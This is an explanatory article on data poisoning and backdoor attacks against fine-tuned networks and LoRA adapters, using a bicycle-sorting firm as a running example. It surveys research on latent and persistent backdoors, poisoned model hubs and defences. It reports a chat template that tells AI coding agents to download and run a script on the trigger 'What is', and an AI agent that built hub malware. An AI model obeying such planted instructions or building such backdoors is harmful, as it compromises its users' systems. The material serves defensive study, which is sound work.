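# Fine-tuning pretrained networks and exposure to poisoning attacks

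## Pretrained networks, fine-tuning and data poisoning

Fine-tuning means training a neural network further, after it has learned from a large, general dataset, so that it does a narrower job. The starting network is called the base model, and usually someone other than the user trained it. Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants or alters training examples so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wishes. A person who fine-tunes gets both the base model's parameters and the training examples from strangers, and either can carry something harmful. The harm depends a good deal on which parameters the user trains, and training fewer of them can block one attack but help another.

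Poisoning attacks predate the current practice of building on other people's networks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers showed how to mislead software that generated signatures for computer worms. Poisoning attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and work on poisoning neural networks picked up about a decade later.

Suppose, as a running example, that a small firm buys second-hand bicycles online. Sellers upload photographs, and the firm wants software that uses these to sort the bicycles into "sound" and "damaged" before a mechanic inspects them. Its staff have labelled two thousand photographs, too few to train a good image network from scratch, so the firm downloads a public image model and adapts it.

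### A network as a feature extractor and a last layer

A photograph enters a network as a long list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a second list of numbers (the biases) and passes every entry through a simple non-linear function. For layer *i* this gives

a_i = φ(W_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

where a_{i−1} is the output of the layer before. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. During training, a program compares the network's answers with the correct labels, computes a number called the loss that grows with the errors, and repeatedly shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. To freeze a parameter is to leave it out of these shifts.

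The layers of a network before the last one form the feature extractor, which turns a photograph *x* into a vector of numbers g(x), its features. The last layer multiplies that vector by a matrix V to get a score for each category, and the network picks the category with the highest score. InceptionV3, a public image network used in the experiments in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), has 2,048 features. Because the last layer receives only the features, it gives nearly the same scores to two photographs with nearly the same features, however different they look to a person, and several poisoning attacks exploit this.

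Transfer learning reuses what a network learned on one task for another. It works because early layers respond to features like edges and simple shapes, which appear in bicycles as much as in the objects the base model originally classified. The base model's last layer scores the wrong categories, so the firm replaces it with a new one that has two outputs.

### Four choices of what to train

Freezing the whole feature extractor and training only the new last layer, also called linear probing, takes the least computation. With 2,048 features and two categories, the firm trains 2 × 2,048 weights and two biases, or 4,098 numbers in all.

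A second option is to train the last few layers and freeze the rest, so that only the later features can adapt to bicycles. Full fine-tuning, also called end-to-end fine-tuning, updates every parameter, starting from the base model's values. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studies a combination of these methods that trains the last layer alone until it performs well, then updates all the parameters. Selective fine-tuning is any method that updates some parameters and freezes the others.

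The fourth choice is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed for large language models. It works on any network built from weight matrices. For each matrix W that the user wants to adapt, LoRA freezes W and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + sBA, with s = α/r

If W has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B is *d* by *r* and A is *r* by *k*. The user picks the rank *r*, and the constant α scales the update. A maps the layer's input of *k* numbers to *r* numbers, and B maps those to *d* numbers, so the update can change the layer's output in at most *r* independent directions.

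Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix trains 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA at rank 16 trains 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers in each of its two matrices, A and B, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the full count. For a square matrix of side *n*, LoRA at rank *r* trains a fraction 2*r*/*n* of the full count, so doubling the rank doubles the number trained, and at rank 2,048 LoRA would train as many numbers as full fine-tuning.

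The trainable fraction of a whole network is similar, though it depends on which matrices get an adapter. An example in Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation uses rank-16 adapters on the query and value matrices in the network's attention blocks and also trains a new last layer. This makes 667,493 of the 86,543,818 parameters trainable, or 0.77%.

Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so BA is zero and the network begins training as an exact copy of the base model. They divide by *r* so that the user can change the rank without retuning everything else. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that BA is a sum of *r* simple pieces, each piece gets the same expected change in the first training step, and dividing by *r* turns the sum into an average. Some people instead use s = α/√r, which Hugging Face's library also offers. With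 α = 32 and rank 16, the usual rule gives s = 2 and the square-root rule gives s = 8, so stating the rank alone does not specify how a model was adapted.

LoRA keeps W fixed, but the layer runs on W′ = W + BA, so the features change, unlike in last-layer training. Because W is still part of the sum, whatever it contained stays in the network unless BA happens to cancel it. Hu and colleagues point out that applying LoRA to every matrix at full rank, and training the biases too, roughly recovers the expressiveness of full fine-tuning.

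The meaning of "fine-tuning" varies between papers. Kumar and colleagues reserve it for updating every parameter and contrast it with linear probing. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, use it for training only a last layer on the same dataset that produced the extractor, and say "transfer learning" when the dataset is new. In the broad sense, fine-tuning is any further training of a base model, whichever parameters change, and includes all of these.

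### What an attacker wants

The firm gets its photographs from strangers, so an attacker can submit poisoned ones. Lu and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by the attacker's aim, and NIST's taxonomy divides them the same way.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on one input. For example, a seller might photograph his bicycle, which has a cracked frame, and then plant training examples so that the sorter will label that photograph "sound" when he submits it.

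A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. For example, a dishonest dealer could get photographs of damaged bicycles with a small yellow sticker on the saddle into the training set under the label "sound", then put the same sticker on every damaged bicycle he sells. The attacker has to act both before training and each time he uses the backdoor.

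Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. For instance, a competitor might give the firm so many misleading examples that the sorter often fails on ordinary photographs and the firm abandons it. Lu and colleagues call this indiscriminate poisoning, and NIST calls it availability poisoning.

Some of these aims are easier to detect than others. NIST notes that untargeted poisoning usually shows up in routine accuracy figures, because it is meant to worsen them. The cracked-frame seller and the sticker dealer both need the sorter to work well on everything else, or the firm would replace it. "Targeted" also has a second meaning. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced backdoors of this kind, calls an attack targeted when the attacker chooses which wrong answer the network gives, so a backdoor can be either targeted or untargeted.

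The sticker dealer's scheme can fail if an employee notices a wrecked bicycle labelled "sound" and corrects the label. Clean-label poison avoids this because its labels look right to a human checker, and the attacker doesn't have to change them. The cracked-frame seller might upload a photograph of a good bicycle, altered so that the network gives it nearly the same features as a photograph of his cracked frame. The alteration is so slight that an employee still labels the photograph "sound". When the last layer learns to classify this photograph as "sound", it tends to classify the cracked frame as "sound" too.

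In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) point out that some published "clean-label" poison images have plainly visible distortions. Their own benchmark allows no pixel value to change by more than 8 on a scale of 255.

Papers express how much data an attacker can poison as a poisoning rate. Lu and colleagues divide the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones, so twenty poisoned photographs among the firm's two thousand give a rate of about 1%. By this definition the rate can exceed 100%, and they call it infinite when the attacker alters the entire training set.

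### How researchers score an attack

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker intended. For targeted poisoning, one attempt is one complete training run. If somebody retrained the firm's sorter a hundred times, each time with poison made for a different photograph, and thirty of those photographs were classified as "sound", as planned, the rate would be 30%. The standard error of that 30% is about 4.6 percentage points, using the formula that Schwarzschild and colleagues use, √(p(1−p)/N), so small differences between attacks mean little. A backdoor takes less computation to test, because each photograph with a sticker counts as an attempt on the same trained model. For untargeted poisoning, the natural measure is the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

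Any score also depends on what the attacker knew. In the sense most relevant to fine-tuning, a white-box attacker knows the exact base model the victim uses, and a black-box attacker does not. If the firm's website names the public model behind its sorter, the cracked-frame seller can download the same file and compute the features his poison will have. If the firm doesn't disclose the model, he must prepare the poison on some other network and hope that it also works on the firm's model.

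NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything, including the training data, and uses "gray-box" for the range of partial knowledge. The attacker in Shafahi and colleagues' work knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues class that attack as white-box, but it would be gray-box under NIST's definitions. Knowledge of the model is a plausible assumption, since many users start from the same few public networks.

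### The two places where poison can sit

All the attackers so far have been people who can get photographs to the firm. The firm also downloaded a base model whose training it did not observe. Poison can be in the user's own training data or in the base model, and the two cases need different analysis at almost every step.

Someone who poisons the photographs controls only a small share of the training examples. The firm chooses the base model, the training procedure and which parameters to train, and the poison can affect the model only through those parameters.

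Gu and colleagues describe an attacker who poisons a base model, which a user then downloads from an online repository and adapts to her own task. The attacker can alter the base model's training procedure at will, or even set its parameters by hand, but he never sees the user's data and has no say in what she trains. A backdoor already present in the base model when the user receives it is an inherited backdoor.

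Replacing the last layer makes the attacker's job harder in one respect. Suppose the base model's trainer taught it to answer "dog" whenever a yellow sticker appears. The firm's new last layer has no "dog" output, but the sticker can still cause errors if it pushes the features far enough from their normal values. Gu and colleagues therefore set a looser goal for this case, which doesn't require a particular wrong answer. The fine-tuned model must do well on the user's clean test data, and on inputs with the trigger its answer must differ from the one an honestly trained base model would have given after the same fine-tuning.

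A reputable publisher could release a base model containing a backdoor without knowing it. Base models often learn from material scraped off the web, and Shafahi and colleagues observe that an attacker can leave poisoned images online and wait for a bot to collect them.

Fine-tuning does not change a frozen layer. Freezing therefore protects the layer from poison in the firm's photographs, but it also preserves anything planted there before the firm downloaded the model, however many clean photographs the firm uses. Freezing can leave the firm exposed even when the base model is clean. Because the frozen features stay the same throughout training, an attacker who knows the base model can design poisoned photographs to exploit those exact features.

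Most experiments study only one source of attack. Lu and colleagues examine what an attacker can do when the feature extractor is fixed and trustworthy, and Schwarzschild and colleagues also assume clean pretraining in their transfer-learning tests. Gu and colleagues instead study cases where the downloaded network itself is compromised. A success rate measured in one setting cannot be assumed to hold in the other, and a firm may face both threats at once.

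### Two meanings of "fine-tuning robustness"

The phrase "fine-tuning robustness" has two uses that are easy to run together. One is how well a model resists poisoned data during fine-tuning. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, call this training-time robustness. They imagine training the same network on a clean dataset and on a poisoned version of it, and measure the distance between the two sets of parameter changes, averaged over training:

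M = E ‖ΔΘ(t) − ΔΘ̃(t)‖

Here ΔΘ(t) is the change after *t* steps on clean data and ΔΘ̃(t) the change on poisoned data. A large M means low robustness. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that M is awkward to analyse, partly because it treats all parameters as equally important, and they replace it with an approximation. M also measures how far the parameters stray rather than whether the cracked frame gets through.

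Robustness can also mean how well some property of the base model survives fine-tuning. The property may be desirable, such as good accuracy on unusual photographs or a language model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. It may also be an inherited backdoor, in which case robustness is bad for the user. NIST describes backdoors that attackers design to survive when the user retrains the last few layers on clean data.

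Kumar and colleagues' analysis of a simplified network helps explain why some of what a network learned in pretraining survives fine-tuning. The network has a linear feature extractor G and a last layer *v*, so its score for input *x* is v·(Gx). Under full fine-tuning, every update to G is a combination of the training inputs, so if a direction *u* in input space is perpendicular to all of those inputs, Gu never changes, however long training continues. Features change for inputs that resemble the training data and stay the same for those that do not, while the last layer, which both kinds of input share, adjusts only to the changed features. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion and use it to explain errors on unfamiliar data.

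The same reasoning suggests that a response to a yellow sticker could largely survive full fine-tuning if none of the firm's training photographs contains a sticker. But this is an inference from a linear model. In a deep network the layers feed into one another, so training on ordinary bicycles can disturb the response to stickers.

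## Deciding to fine-tune and listing what must be trusted

The bicycle firm adapts a public model because it has too few photographs to train its own, but the cost of training one would be reason enough. Public hubs, websites where people share trained networks, give away models that somebody else has paid to train. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), a paper on poisoning attacks, attributes the popularity of transfer learning to this saving.

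Fine-tuning saves more with large language models because they cost far more to train from scratch. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that LoRA and similar methods let individual developers adapt these models at fairly low cost. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main public hub, says that training on a specific task often narrows the gap between a small model and a leading one. A firm without suitable computers can upload its examples to a hosted fine-tuning service, and the provider does the training.

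### How many public models descend from other models

Hugging Face's hub grew to more than two million public models during 2025. Nobody knows exactly what share of them were derived from other models, because the hub relies on uploaders to name the parent. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30% of models have a parent listed. Some of the rest have no parent, and others have one that the uploader left out.

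In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models into family trees, using only the links that uploaders had logged. They could compare licences across 320,065 parent-child pairs, so there are at least hundreds of thousands of derived models. They also found that a parent's description page is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models have a page containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

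Counts for a single model family are firmer. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had more than 113,000 derivatives in March 2026 by Hugging Face's count, or over 200,000 including every model that only tags Qwen. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that gives 151,448 derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. Five months at that pace would add about 30,000, so the two Hugging Face counts are roughly consistent. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000, which is presumably based on a looser definition.

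Adapters, the small files of B and A matrices that LoRA produces, make up a growing part of this. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the group of methods that includes LoRA, accounted for 0.7% of downloads among the hub's most downloaded models up to 2022 and 8.8% in 2025. The share in actual use can be higher, as in one commercial image-generation service where 22.3% of requests used at least one LoRA adapter, according to *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026).

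*We Should Chart an Atlas* found that people mostly use adapters for generative models but fine-tune classifiers in full. A bicycle sorter is a classifier, so the usual practice would be to fine-tune all of it.

### What the alternatives require the user to trust

If the firm trains from scratch, it doesn't have to trust a base model. But it needs far more data, and would have to scrape or buy most of it, so it would be trusting more strangers for its photographs than if it fine-tuned.

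The firm could instead prompt an unmodified general model, sending each photograph with a written instruction to look for damage. It would then have no training set of its own for sellers to poison. But it would still have to trust whoever trained the model and, if the model runs remotely, the company that runs it. Sellers could also still try to mislead the model through its input. Li and colleagues treat such attacks, including ones that work through examples in the prompt, as a separate subject because they don't change the model's parameters.

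Prompting also avoids a risk that exists even without an attacker. In Li and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on harmless examples could weaken the safety behaviour of language models trained to follow instructions. This matters more for a chatbot than for a model that sorts bicycles.

For two thousand photographs and a narrow task, fine-tuning is still probably the right choice, but the firm should know who can tamper with each part it takes from outside.

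### What comes from outside

The publisher of a base model can tamper with its weights, and so can anyone who handles them afterwards. Longpre and colleagues describe a layer of intermediaries who compress, adapt and repackage other people's models, and three such groups accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models. A firm that downloads a repackaged copy has to trust the repackager as well as the original publisher.

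The chain of models and data that must be trusted goes back further than the publisher. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced Olmo 3 Instruct, an openly documented language model, to 409 upstream models, datasets and other artefacts, up to eight steps back. These counts are minimums because they include only what each maker documented. Longpre and colleagues found that disclosure has declined, with models that have disclosed, available training data falling from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

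An attacker who tampers with base weights needs to know almost nothing about the firm, but he must plant an inherited backdoor, one that survives whatever training the firm does later. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this "model poisoning" when the attacker controls the training procedure, and reserves "data poisoning" for cases where he supplies only examples and the victim does the training.

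**Scraped or bought data.** Anyone who can publish an image where a scraper will find it can tamper with scraped data, and a data seller can tamper with everything they sell. An attacker who targets scraped data needs to know where the firm looks and how it assigns labels. Fendley and colleagues point out that many data-poisoning papers also assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can therefore test the attack beforehand. Published success rates may therefore overstate how often a real attacker would succeed.

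Some attacks need less knowledge. *Osmosis Distillation* (2026) considers the small synthetic datasets that people use to speed up fine-tuning. The attacker hides a second task in such a dataset and publishes it, without knowing the victim's network, training algorithm or parameters.

**Submitted data** is the easiest way for the cracked-frame seller to poison the model, because the firm invites him to send photographs. He only needs to know that submissions end up in the training set. He may also get feedback, since he can roughly infer from the firm's offer for each bicycle how the sorter classified it. How many photographs he would need depends on the attack and on which parameters the firm trains.

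**Third-party adapters.** Li and colleagues describe an attacker who releases a backdoored adapter on a sharing site and waits for people to merge it into their own copy of the model. He plays no part in the victim's training, but he has full control over BA in W′ = W + sBA. He must know the base model, and he does because he chooses it and advertises the adapter for it.

Users cannot easily check adapters. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) randomly sampled 80 adapters from name searches for two families of base model, and only six passed an audit for the base they were supposed to fit. Of those that loaded, 66% were for a different base, and another 18% had weights so close to zero that they would barely change the model. This looks like careless labelling rather than an attack, and the name search probably brought in some of the mismatches. Even so, a malicious adapter would not stand out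 much among so many that fail the audit.

**The hosted training service.** The provider, a dishonest employee or an intruder could swap the base model, alter the examples or edit the finished weights. None of them would have to guess the data or the model, because the provider holds both.

### The provider's position

Customers can also attack a hosted fine-tuning service. Li and colleagues list the fine-tuning interface as a separate entry point, where the attacker can only upload data and see the model's answers. For example, an attacker might try to remove a language model's refusals and then use the resulting model.

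The provider can't easily vet these uploads because it doesn't know what each customer's task should look like, and a filter that rejects harmful text will still pass harmless examples that weaken safety behaviour. Honest customers can also upload poison without knowing it. If the bicycle firm used a hosted service, it would upload the cracked-frame seller's photographs with the rest, correctly labelled, and neither the firm nor the provider would notice anything wrong. The provider can limit the damage by storing each customer's changes in a separate adapter, so that one customer's poison doesn't affect the others' models.

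The provider's choice of base model also affects what a malicious customer knows. Hugging Face notes that Thinking Machines built the model options for Tinker, its training service, entirely on open weights. A customer of such a service can download the same weights and prepare an attack outside the service, while a customer of a service with a secret base model can only probe the model through the service.

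### Why a popular base model helps an attacker

A white-box attacker needs the exact base model, which has become easier to guess as fine-tuning has concentrated on one model family. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adaptations of leading open language models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. An attacker who knows only that a company recently adapted an open language model can guess Qwen and will usually be right.

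An attacker who knows the model family may still not know the exact model. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, so he has to choose among them or make poison that works on several. Downloads are concentrated in the small ones, which narrows the search. Often he needn't guess, because someone who publishes a fine-tuned model on the hub can name its parent in a public tag. These figures are for language models, and the bicycle firm's attacker would have to make a similar guess about image networks.

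Knowing a model's starting weights can help an attacker poison its later training. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) tested this on models that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The experimenters trained a model on half of the unlabelled data and gave its weights to the attacker, who then poisoned 0.1% of the unlabelled dataset, all within the other half. When training resumed, the attack succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, and the paper reports that this beat its baseline attack. With ten trials, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so the improvement is more certain than its size.

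Knowing the base model also helps an attacker who can't change the training data. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (2019) assumed access only to the public pretrained network and crafted inputs to fool models adapted from it. This is not a poisoning attack, since it leaves the training data alone. An attacker without the weights can train substitute networks. The black-box attacker in *Bullseye Polytope* does this with the data used to train the victim's feature extractor, which he is assumed to know.

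This is not a reason for the firm to pick an obscure base model, since fewer people will have examined the file and its publisher may be harder to identify. Keeping its choice of model private is easier, but only slows an attacker down.

### What people have found outside the laboratory

Tampered models on public hubs are well documented, and almost all of those researchers have found are ordinary malware. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between March and May 2026. They flagged 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face, and describe two of those as real-world malware. One of the two was presented as a Qwen2 language model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it contained no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte program that gave an outsider control of the victim's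 computer. It had 108 downloads in three days.

Other cases follow the same pattern:

- A copycat of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and installed software that stole passwords and other data, as reported in The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). It showed about 244,000 downloads, a number the attackers had probably inflated.
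- Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, describes files with names like "lora_weights.bin" that searched the victim's computer and contacted outside servers when a user loaded them.
- In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake "tuned" Llama model that held a credential stealer in place of weights. An AI agent had built it and leaked its own keys during a test, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

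The case closest to a backdoor came from a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports five malicious models with 2,428 total downloads. All five abused the chat template, a small script in the model file that the user's software applies to every prompt. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the attacker used the template in three of them to instruct AI coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". The phrase works like a backdoor trigger, but the attacker wrote the instruction into the template instead of training the model to respond to it.

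None of these cases is poisoning proper. This is only weak evidence that poisoning is rare, because the scanners check for something else. Ali and Case run each model and watch what it does to the computer, such as opening network connections. A sorter that calls a cracked frame "sound" does nothing unusual to the computer, so their tool would pass it. The usual precautions have the same gap. Ali and Case note that formats like SafeTensors prevent a file from running code when it loads, which blocks much of this malware. But these formats can also store a poisoned network's weights.

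Official guidance doesn't settle how common poisoning is either. NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks, which helps a firm work out what could happen to it, but it doesn't count incidents. Ali and Case matched the behaviour they saw to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that intruders use against computer systems in general. For the bicycle firm, malware is the better documented danger and has better tools against it, while poisoning is harder to rule out.

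### Poisoning a model to get free work out of it

An attacker may want free use of a model rather than wrong answers from it. In *Enjoy Without Payment* (January 2026), Zhao, Lei and colleagues described the model parasitic attack, in which the attacker poisons the fine-tuning data so that the finished model performs an extra task of his choosing while still doing the job its owner wanted. He then uses the owner's service for his own task, and the owner pays for it.

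Suppose someone wants to use the bicycle firm's sorter to classify photographs of parcels as intact or crushed. He plants examples in the firm's data so that the sorter learns to answer "sound" for an intact parcel and "damaged" for a crushed one, then submits his photographs through the firm's upload page. Crude parcel photographs would be easy to spot, so he has to disguise the planted examples. Zhao and colleagues generate poisoned examples by searching for small, controlled changes to benign ones, guided by a measure computed on the features. The sorter has only two outputs, so he can get only one of two answers for each photograph.

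*Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (2021) introduced a similar attack and gave two reasons to worry about it. The attacker saves the cost of running his own model, and the hijacked model's owner may be held responsible for a hidden task that is illegal or unethical. The attack in *Osmosis Distillation* has the same aim but works through synthetic datasets.

This aim doesn't fit neatly into the categories of targeted poisoning, backdoors or untargeted poisoning. The sorter's accuracy on bicycles stays high, so a routine test won't reveal the attack, and the firm has no misclassified bicycle to investigate. The firm's best clue may be photographs in the upload log that look unlike what a bicycle seller would send.

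### Entry points and where the user can act

| Entry point | What the attacker needs to know | Where the user can act |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Little about the user; roughly how people adapt the model | Choosing and downloading the model; testing it after fine-tuning |
| Scraped or bought data | Where the user gets data and who labels it; for the stronger attacks, the base model | Collecting and filtering data; choosing which parameters to train |
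| Submitted data | That submissions reach the training set; for the stronger attacks, the base model | Limiting and checking each person's submissions; choosing which parameters to train |
| Third-party adapter | The base model it fits, which the attacker picks | Checking the adapter's source and base before merging; testing the merged model |
| Hosted service, with a dishonest insider or an intruder | Nothing more, since the provider holds both data and model | Choosing the provider; testing the finished model |
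| Hosted service, with a malicious customer | The model's answers, or its full weights if the base is public | The provider acts, by screening uploads and testing the model before serving it |

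## Choosing a base model that may carry a backdoor

Suppose the bicycle firm's two thousand photographs are all genuine and correctly labelled, and any poison came with the base model. Whether the attacker's backdoor still works after fine-tuning depends on how much of the base model the firm's training changes and how well the attacker predicted that change.

### Latent backdoors

An ordinary backdoor targets one of the model's output classes, which a user discards when replacing the last layer. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by linking the trigger to features instead, and called the result a latent backdoor.

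The attacker picks a category that he expects some future user to add, such as the face of a particular employee. He alters the base model so that any image with the trigger produces nearly the same activations at some internal layer as a real photograph of that employee. The published model has no output for the employee, so nobody can find the backdoor by testing the model's outputs. When a company later fine-tunes the model on clean data to recognise its staff, the model learns to connect those activations to the employee's name, and the trigger starts to work.

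Write F_K(x) for the output of the first K layers and h for all the layers after them. If an image x′ with the trigger and a real photograph *t* of the employee satisfy

F_K(x′) ≈ F_K(t)

then h(F_K(x′)) ≈ h(F_K(t)) for any reasonably smooth h. A user who freezes the first K layers trains only h, so no amount of clean data helps. The better she teaches h to recognise the employee, the more reliably the trigger works.

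Yao and colleagues tested this attack on handwritten digits, traffic signs, faces and irises, using at most 50 images of the target category. It succeeded 96.6% of the time on digits and 100% on the other three. On faces, accuracy on clean images was 91.8%, compared with 97.4% for a model adapted from a clean base. On the other tasks, it was either higher than the clean-base model's accuracy or at most 1.3 percentage points lower. A user who has only the poisoned base model can't make this comparison. With a single image of the target, the attack succeeded between 47% and 92% of the time.

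They then varied the number of frozen layers in the 16-layer face recogniser, which had the backdoor in layer 14. The attack always succeeded with 14 or 15 layers frozen, but success fell to 0% when training reached any layer before the fourteenth. In the slides for their conference talk, *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Yao, Li and colleagues instead report that training layer 14 itself is enough to stop the attack.

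The drop is probably so sharp because the attack needs triggered images to have the same features as real photographs of the employee, and clean training does nothing to keep the two matched. The user's training data includes real photographs of the employee, so their features move when she trains the earlier layers. No training image contains the trigger, so the features of triggered images move differently. Yao and colleagues don't analyse this, but it fits Kumar and colleagues' linear analysis, in which the response to an unseen sticker can survive full fine-tuning. Even if that response doesn't change, the attack can fail because the target category's features have moved away from it.

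Accuracy on the face data fell as the user trained more layers. The dataset had about 6,000 images of 65 people, or roughly 90 each, and a network with many free parameters and few examples starts to memorise the examples. Yao and colleagues show the fall only as a curve, but accuracy was 91.8% with 14 layers frozen and the chart's axis stops at 80%, so the loss was probably less than 12 points. That is still a large loss to accept for protection against a backdoor that may not exist.

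A user could reduce the computation by training only the layers an attacker could plausibly use, but she doesn't know which those are. In these experiments, the attack worked well only from about the last convolutional layer or the first fully connected layer onwards. Earlier layers have far more outputs, around 25,000 in the face model, and the attacker's optimisation often failed to converge there. Yao and colleagues expected that an attacker with more data and computing power might succeed. They suggest that the user simulate the attack on the downloaded model to find the earliest layer where it works, but this would be difficult for a company without machine-learning expertise.

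The attacker can also influence the user's choice of layers, because the publisher of a base model normally recommends which ones to freeze. This attacker recommends freezing the layers that hold the backdoor. The advice would not have looked odd, since Google and Facebook, in their tutorials at the time, also recommended training only the last layer.

A year later, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, attacked image and heart-signal classifiers with backdoors meant to withstand retraining and pruning (removing little-used parts of a network). They placed the backdoor where fine-tuning changes the weights least. But they too assumed that the user froze the first K layers, so training every layer remained a possible defense.

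### Backdoors that survive full fine-tuning

The 2019 result may not hold for every backdoor, so a user with enough data cannot count on removing an inherited one by training every layer. Ordinary backdoors often weaken with such training. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that existing attacks on language models lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of clean fine-tuning, but backdoors they built to last kept more than 99%. They also found that training methods meant to stop a model forgetting earlier tasks help the backdoor persist, which makes sense, since these methods preserve what the model learned earlier, including the backdoor.

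Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove even ordinary backdoors. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in a Qwen language model that operates software tools, then acted as a user who has the model file but doesn't know the trigger. They fine-tuned the model to respond to a new, unrelated trigger, which erased about 56% of the planted backdoors. In some of the other cases the original trigger still worked, and in others it set off the new response instead. When they planted two to four backdoors at once, the same fine-tuning erased only about 36%.

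Backdoors can also survive clean fine-tuning in robot models. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) placed backdoors in modules that fine-tuning rarely changes, and after clean fine-tuning the attacks still had success rates of 95.3% on one simulated benchmark and 79.8% on real robot tasks.

The result closest to the bicycle firm's situation comes from *Poison-then-Hide* (November 2026), in which Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues studied vision encoders, which extract features from images. They assumed that the user trains every layer on clean data. Their backdoor lies dormant in the published model until the user's own fine-tuning activates it. In one test the user adapted a ResNet-50, a common image network, to sort aerial photographs into 45 types of scene. The trigger worked 0.01% of the time before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards, and accuracy on clean photographs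 was 93%. The best of four older attacks reached 22% in the same test. The latent backdoor reached 2%, about the same as guessing among 45 categories, which agrees with the 2019 finding that full fine-tuning removes it.

The highest success rate, 97%, is less impressive than the 87% because it comes from a task with only two categories, tissue with and without a tumour. The usual measure counts images that already belonged to the attacker's category as successes, so a trigger that does nothing scores about 50% on such a task. Two older attacks reached 97% as well. Jin and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which counts only images whose answer the trigger changes. On tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data, the new attack scored 92% by the usual measure. By the stricter one, it scored 72% and the best older attack scored 63%.

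Having a lot of clean data didn't protect the user in a digit-recognition test by Jin and colleagues. The attack still succeeded 55% of the time when the user had about 200 times as much data as the attacker. The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA didn't matter much in that test either. The attack succeeded 54% of the time after full fine-tuning and 55% after LoRA training of 2.54% of the parameters, though they ran LoRA only once.

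The attack is seriously limited because the attacker must anticipate the user's task. He needs a small collection of images from the same kind of task, and the target category must mean the same thing in both. Some mismatch is tolerable, as the hospital test shows. But when Jin and colleagues prepared a backdoor on photographs of house numbers and the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the stricter success rate was 0.04%, even though the ten categories were identical. The backdoor also disappeared when the user's data included the same images the attacker had poisoned, with their correct labels.

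An attacker who wanted to reach the bicycle firm this way would have to guess that somebody will sort bicycles by damage, then collect photographs of bicycles in advance. That seems like too much work for the gain from selling one cracked frame. A hospital's tumour classifier is easier to foresee and more worth attacking.

Jin and colleagues tried seven defences, and six did not reliably remove the backdoor. All the figures below are for the aerial photographs.

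| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs possible triggers for each category | Flagged one of five fine-tuned models, and suspected the wrong categories |
| DECREE | Reconstructs possible triggers from the features | Flagged none |
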